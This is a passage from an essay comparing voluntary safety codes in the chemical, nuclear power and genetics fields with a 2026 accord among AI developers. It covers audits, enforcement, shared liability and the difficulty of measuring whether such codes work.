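From 2005 the association required outside auditors to certify every member, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first audits. Two later studies compared members with other chemical companies from 1996 to 2010. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

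One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system, and a company can track its pollution well while still polluting heavily. Certification may also have had little left to improve, because laws and regulations had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. An early draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the share covered rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002.

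King later took a more favorable view. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he credits the industry with responding constructively to his criticism and says members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But the research he cites came out in 2005, the year certification began, so it is weak evidence of what certification achieved.

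The 2026 Accord could have similar results. Its auditors are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, not just whether they exist. This is a better test, but it could add little if each company decides what counts as working.

Chemical distributors, who buy from manufacturers and resell, adopted a stricter code. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check their distributors, who grew tired of facing a different audit from every supplier. The distributors' association therefore made outside verification compulsory. It expelled three members in 1995 and nine more later, all for refusing to take part. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners.

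Expulsion also seems to affect who joins. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes a comparison of four trade associations' programmes, in which those with a history of expelling members did not attract the more polluting companies.

A large customer, such as a bank, could apply the distributors' lesson to AI by refusing to buy from any developer that hadn't passed an outside audit. It wouldn't have to wait for the Accord's signatories to punish one another, and by deciding alone, it would avoid most of the antitrust risk that rivals face when they agree on a punishment.

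### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They promised to open their plants to its inspectors and to aim for standards above the legal minimum. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the result as a transformation in nuclear safety. The title refers to the utilities' belief that one more serious accident at any plant could ruin them all.

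INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other utilities, who watch the operators at work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Every year the industry's chief executives meet in a closed session, where INPO shows them a ranking of performers from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so poor ratings also cost money.

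If embarrassment and higher premiums fail, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can close a plant. King and Lenox note that INPO has twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. The best-known test of the system was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the NRC shut down in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had pressed the plant's owner for years without much success, but peer pressure worked much better once the NRC had acted. In early 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO sent the owner's directors a damning assessment, and the owner's president and chairman soon left.

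Plants became more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly a plant runs, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO was not the only cause, since the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and utilities lose money whenever a reactor stops.

The system could also miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Just before the discovery, the plant had top marks on all 17 of the NRC's performance indicators. Lochbaum (2017), a longtime critic of the industry, blames managers who repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

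The NRC was not always a strict regulator, either. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to industry pressure. INPO may not have needed the NRC to be strict about everything, as long as utilities believed the NRC would close a plant in a bad enough case.

### What the executives knew

At INPO's private session, executives learn how the plants rank and see one another learning it. The ranking, including which plant came last, is therefore common knowledge among them. Game theorists would call this public monitoring, even though the session is closed to the public.

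The nuclear utilities worked hard to keep the safety reports of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) secret. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could withhold the reports from a campaign group, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally make them public. Secrecy probably made plant staff more willing to talk about their mistakes, but it also meant that people living near a badly rated plant couldn't find out about its rating.

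For a stag hunt among utilities, it was enough that the executives shared knowledge of what the other utilities were doing, and the neighbours' opinion mattered less. But the executives' shared knowledge came from INPO's ratings, so if its inspectors missed something, every executive could be confidently wrong about the same plant.

AI companies could copy the closed session quite easily, since the Accord's signatories already plan to meet regularly about standards. The conditions that made executives accept it would be harder to copy. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists several: the utilities had been through one transforming accident, mostly served separate regions, used essentially the same technology and had no trade secrets to protect. A utility that spent an extra month on maintenance didn't lose its customers to a faster one. In terms of the two labs' game, a utility lost little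 by being careful when others weren't, so it didn't need to trust them much.

### Genetics

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

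In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, but that scientists should continue to put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

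Berg later wrote that all scientists had observed the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, but it would have been hard to gain much from cheating. The field was small, many of its leaders knew one another, and scientists get credit for experiments by publishing them. Publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. An AI company, however, can profit from a secret model by using it in its own research.

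The request was also a good basis for shared expectations because it named specific experiments, asked for a pause of months rather than years, and appeared in journals that everyone in the field read.

After 1976, scientists who broke the guidelines risked their funding. Competition led to at least one breach. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and lost research funding as a result.

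People still disagree about whether Asilomar was a success. Its admirers say scientists noticed a possible danger before anyone got hurt, stopped, and resumed carefully. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter because the feared dangers never appeared. The NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. Other critics think the organisers defined the problem too narrowly, by setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering people, and so helped scientists avoid legislation.

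If the experiments were harmless, the moratorium prevented no disasters, but it still shows that competitors can stop together for a few months. The omission of weapons is more troubling for AI. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was secretly building a programme to make biological weapons with the new techniques. Scientists who wanted recognition from one another kept the agreement, but it did not restrain those who worked in secret for a state.

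### How AI developers compare

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Genetics | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who took part | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 companies in the early 1990s | Every US nuclear utility, a few dozen in all | Most of a small research field | Six companies in the 2026 Accord |
| What one party's accident could cost the rest | Reputation | Reputation, their licences and part of the bill | Freedom to do research | Reputation and stricter laws |
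| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Foreign competitors | Many | Hardly any | Many, most of whom joined in | Strong ones in China, outside the Accord |
| Who could force compliance | Regulators, but only where the law already applied | The NRC, by closing a plant | The NIH, by withdrawing funds | California, New York and the EU, mostly through fines |

AI developers have the advantage of being few. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and one careless company is much easier to notice among six than among 160. But the small number helps only if the group includes the important competitors, as it did in nuclear power.

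AI companies are much less obviously harmed by one another's accidents. King and Lenox report that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so all of them suffered after Bhopal. After OpenAI's August pause, by contrast, Anthropic could point to its own guardrails. A company that expects to gain customers from a rival's accident has less reason to help prevent it, at least until an accident is bad enough to discredit the whole industry.

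Nuclear operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. Suppose six AI developers agreed to split the cost of any accident equally. If one of them caused $12 million in damage, each would pay $2 million, so the other five would have a good reason to watch it. But the company that caused the accident would also pay $2 million instead of $12 million, which would make it less careful, so shared liability needs to be combined with inspections.

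Speed may be the most serious difference between these industries and AI. The chemical association took seven years to set a deadline for full compliance and sixteen to require outside certification. In aviation, which Wildeford gives as a more successful example, airlines' voluntary standards became the foundation for federal rules, but this took decades. Inspecting a nuclear reactor every two years makes sense because it changes little between inspections, whereas an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

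The chemical and nuclear codes also followed disasters that had shown everyone what the codes were meant to prevent. Wildeford warns that an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. Of the three groups, only the geneticists acted before an accident, and they gave up the least. They paused a few kinds of experiment for a few months and carried on with other work.

No US agency inspects AI developers and has the power to close them down, as the NRC can close a nuclear reactor. Power over funding, like the NIH's, wouldn't help much, because the leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers.

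### The problem of who joins

Any study of a voluntary code has to estimate what its members would have done without it. If careful companies score 8 on safety and careless ones 4 whether or not they sign a code, the code has no effect. But members will look twice as safe as non-members if only the careful companies join, and the code will look harmful if only the careless ones join to deflect criticism.

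Researchers could try to correct for this in the chemical industry because they had well over a thousand non-members for comparison. INPO has no non-members to compare, since every utility joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that this is typical of concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a code at about the same time. Any study of the Accord will face the same difficulty. If the six signatories are more careful than other developers, it may be because they are richer or because regulators watch them more closely.

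Three famous cases also can't show which conditions mattered most. INPO had few members, weak competition, shared liability and a regulator behind it, and nobody can observe how it would have performed without one of these. The cases may not be typical either, since people are more likely to write books about a striking success or failure than about a code that made a modest difference.

King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries because outsiders have so little data. They had ten years of emissions figures only because the law required both members and non-members to report them. California and New York similarly require incident reports from large AI developers, including those that have signed no voluntary commitments. There are too few developers for the kind of statistical analysis that was possible with 3,606 chemical plants, but the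 reports could show whether companies that made commitments have fewer incidents than those that didn't.
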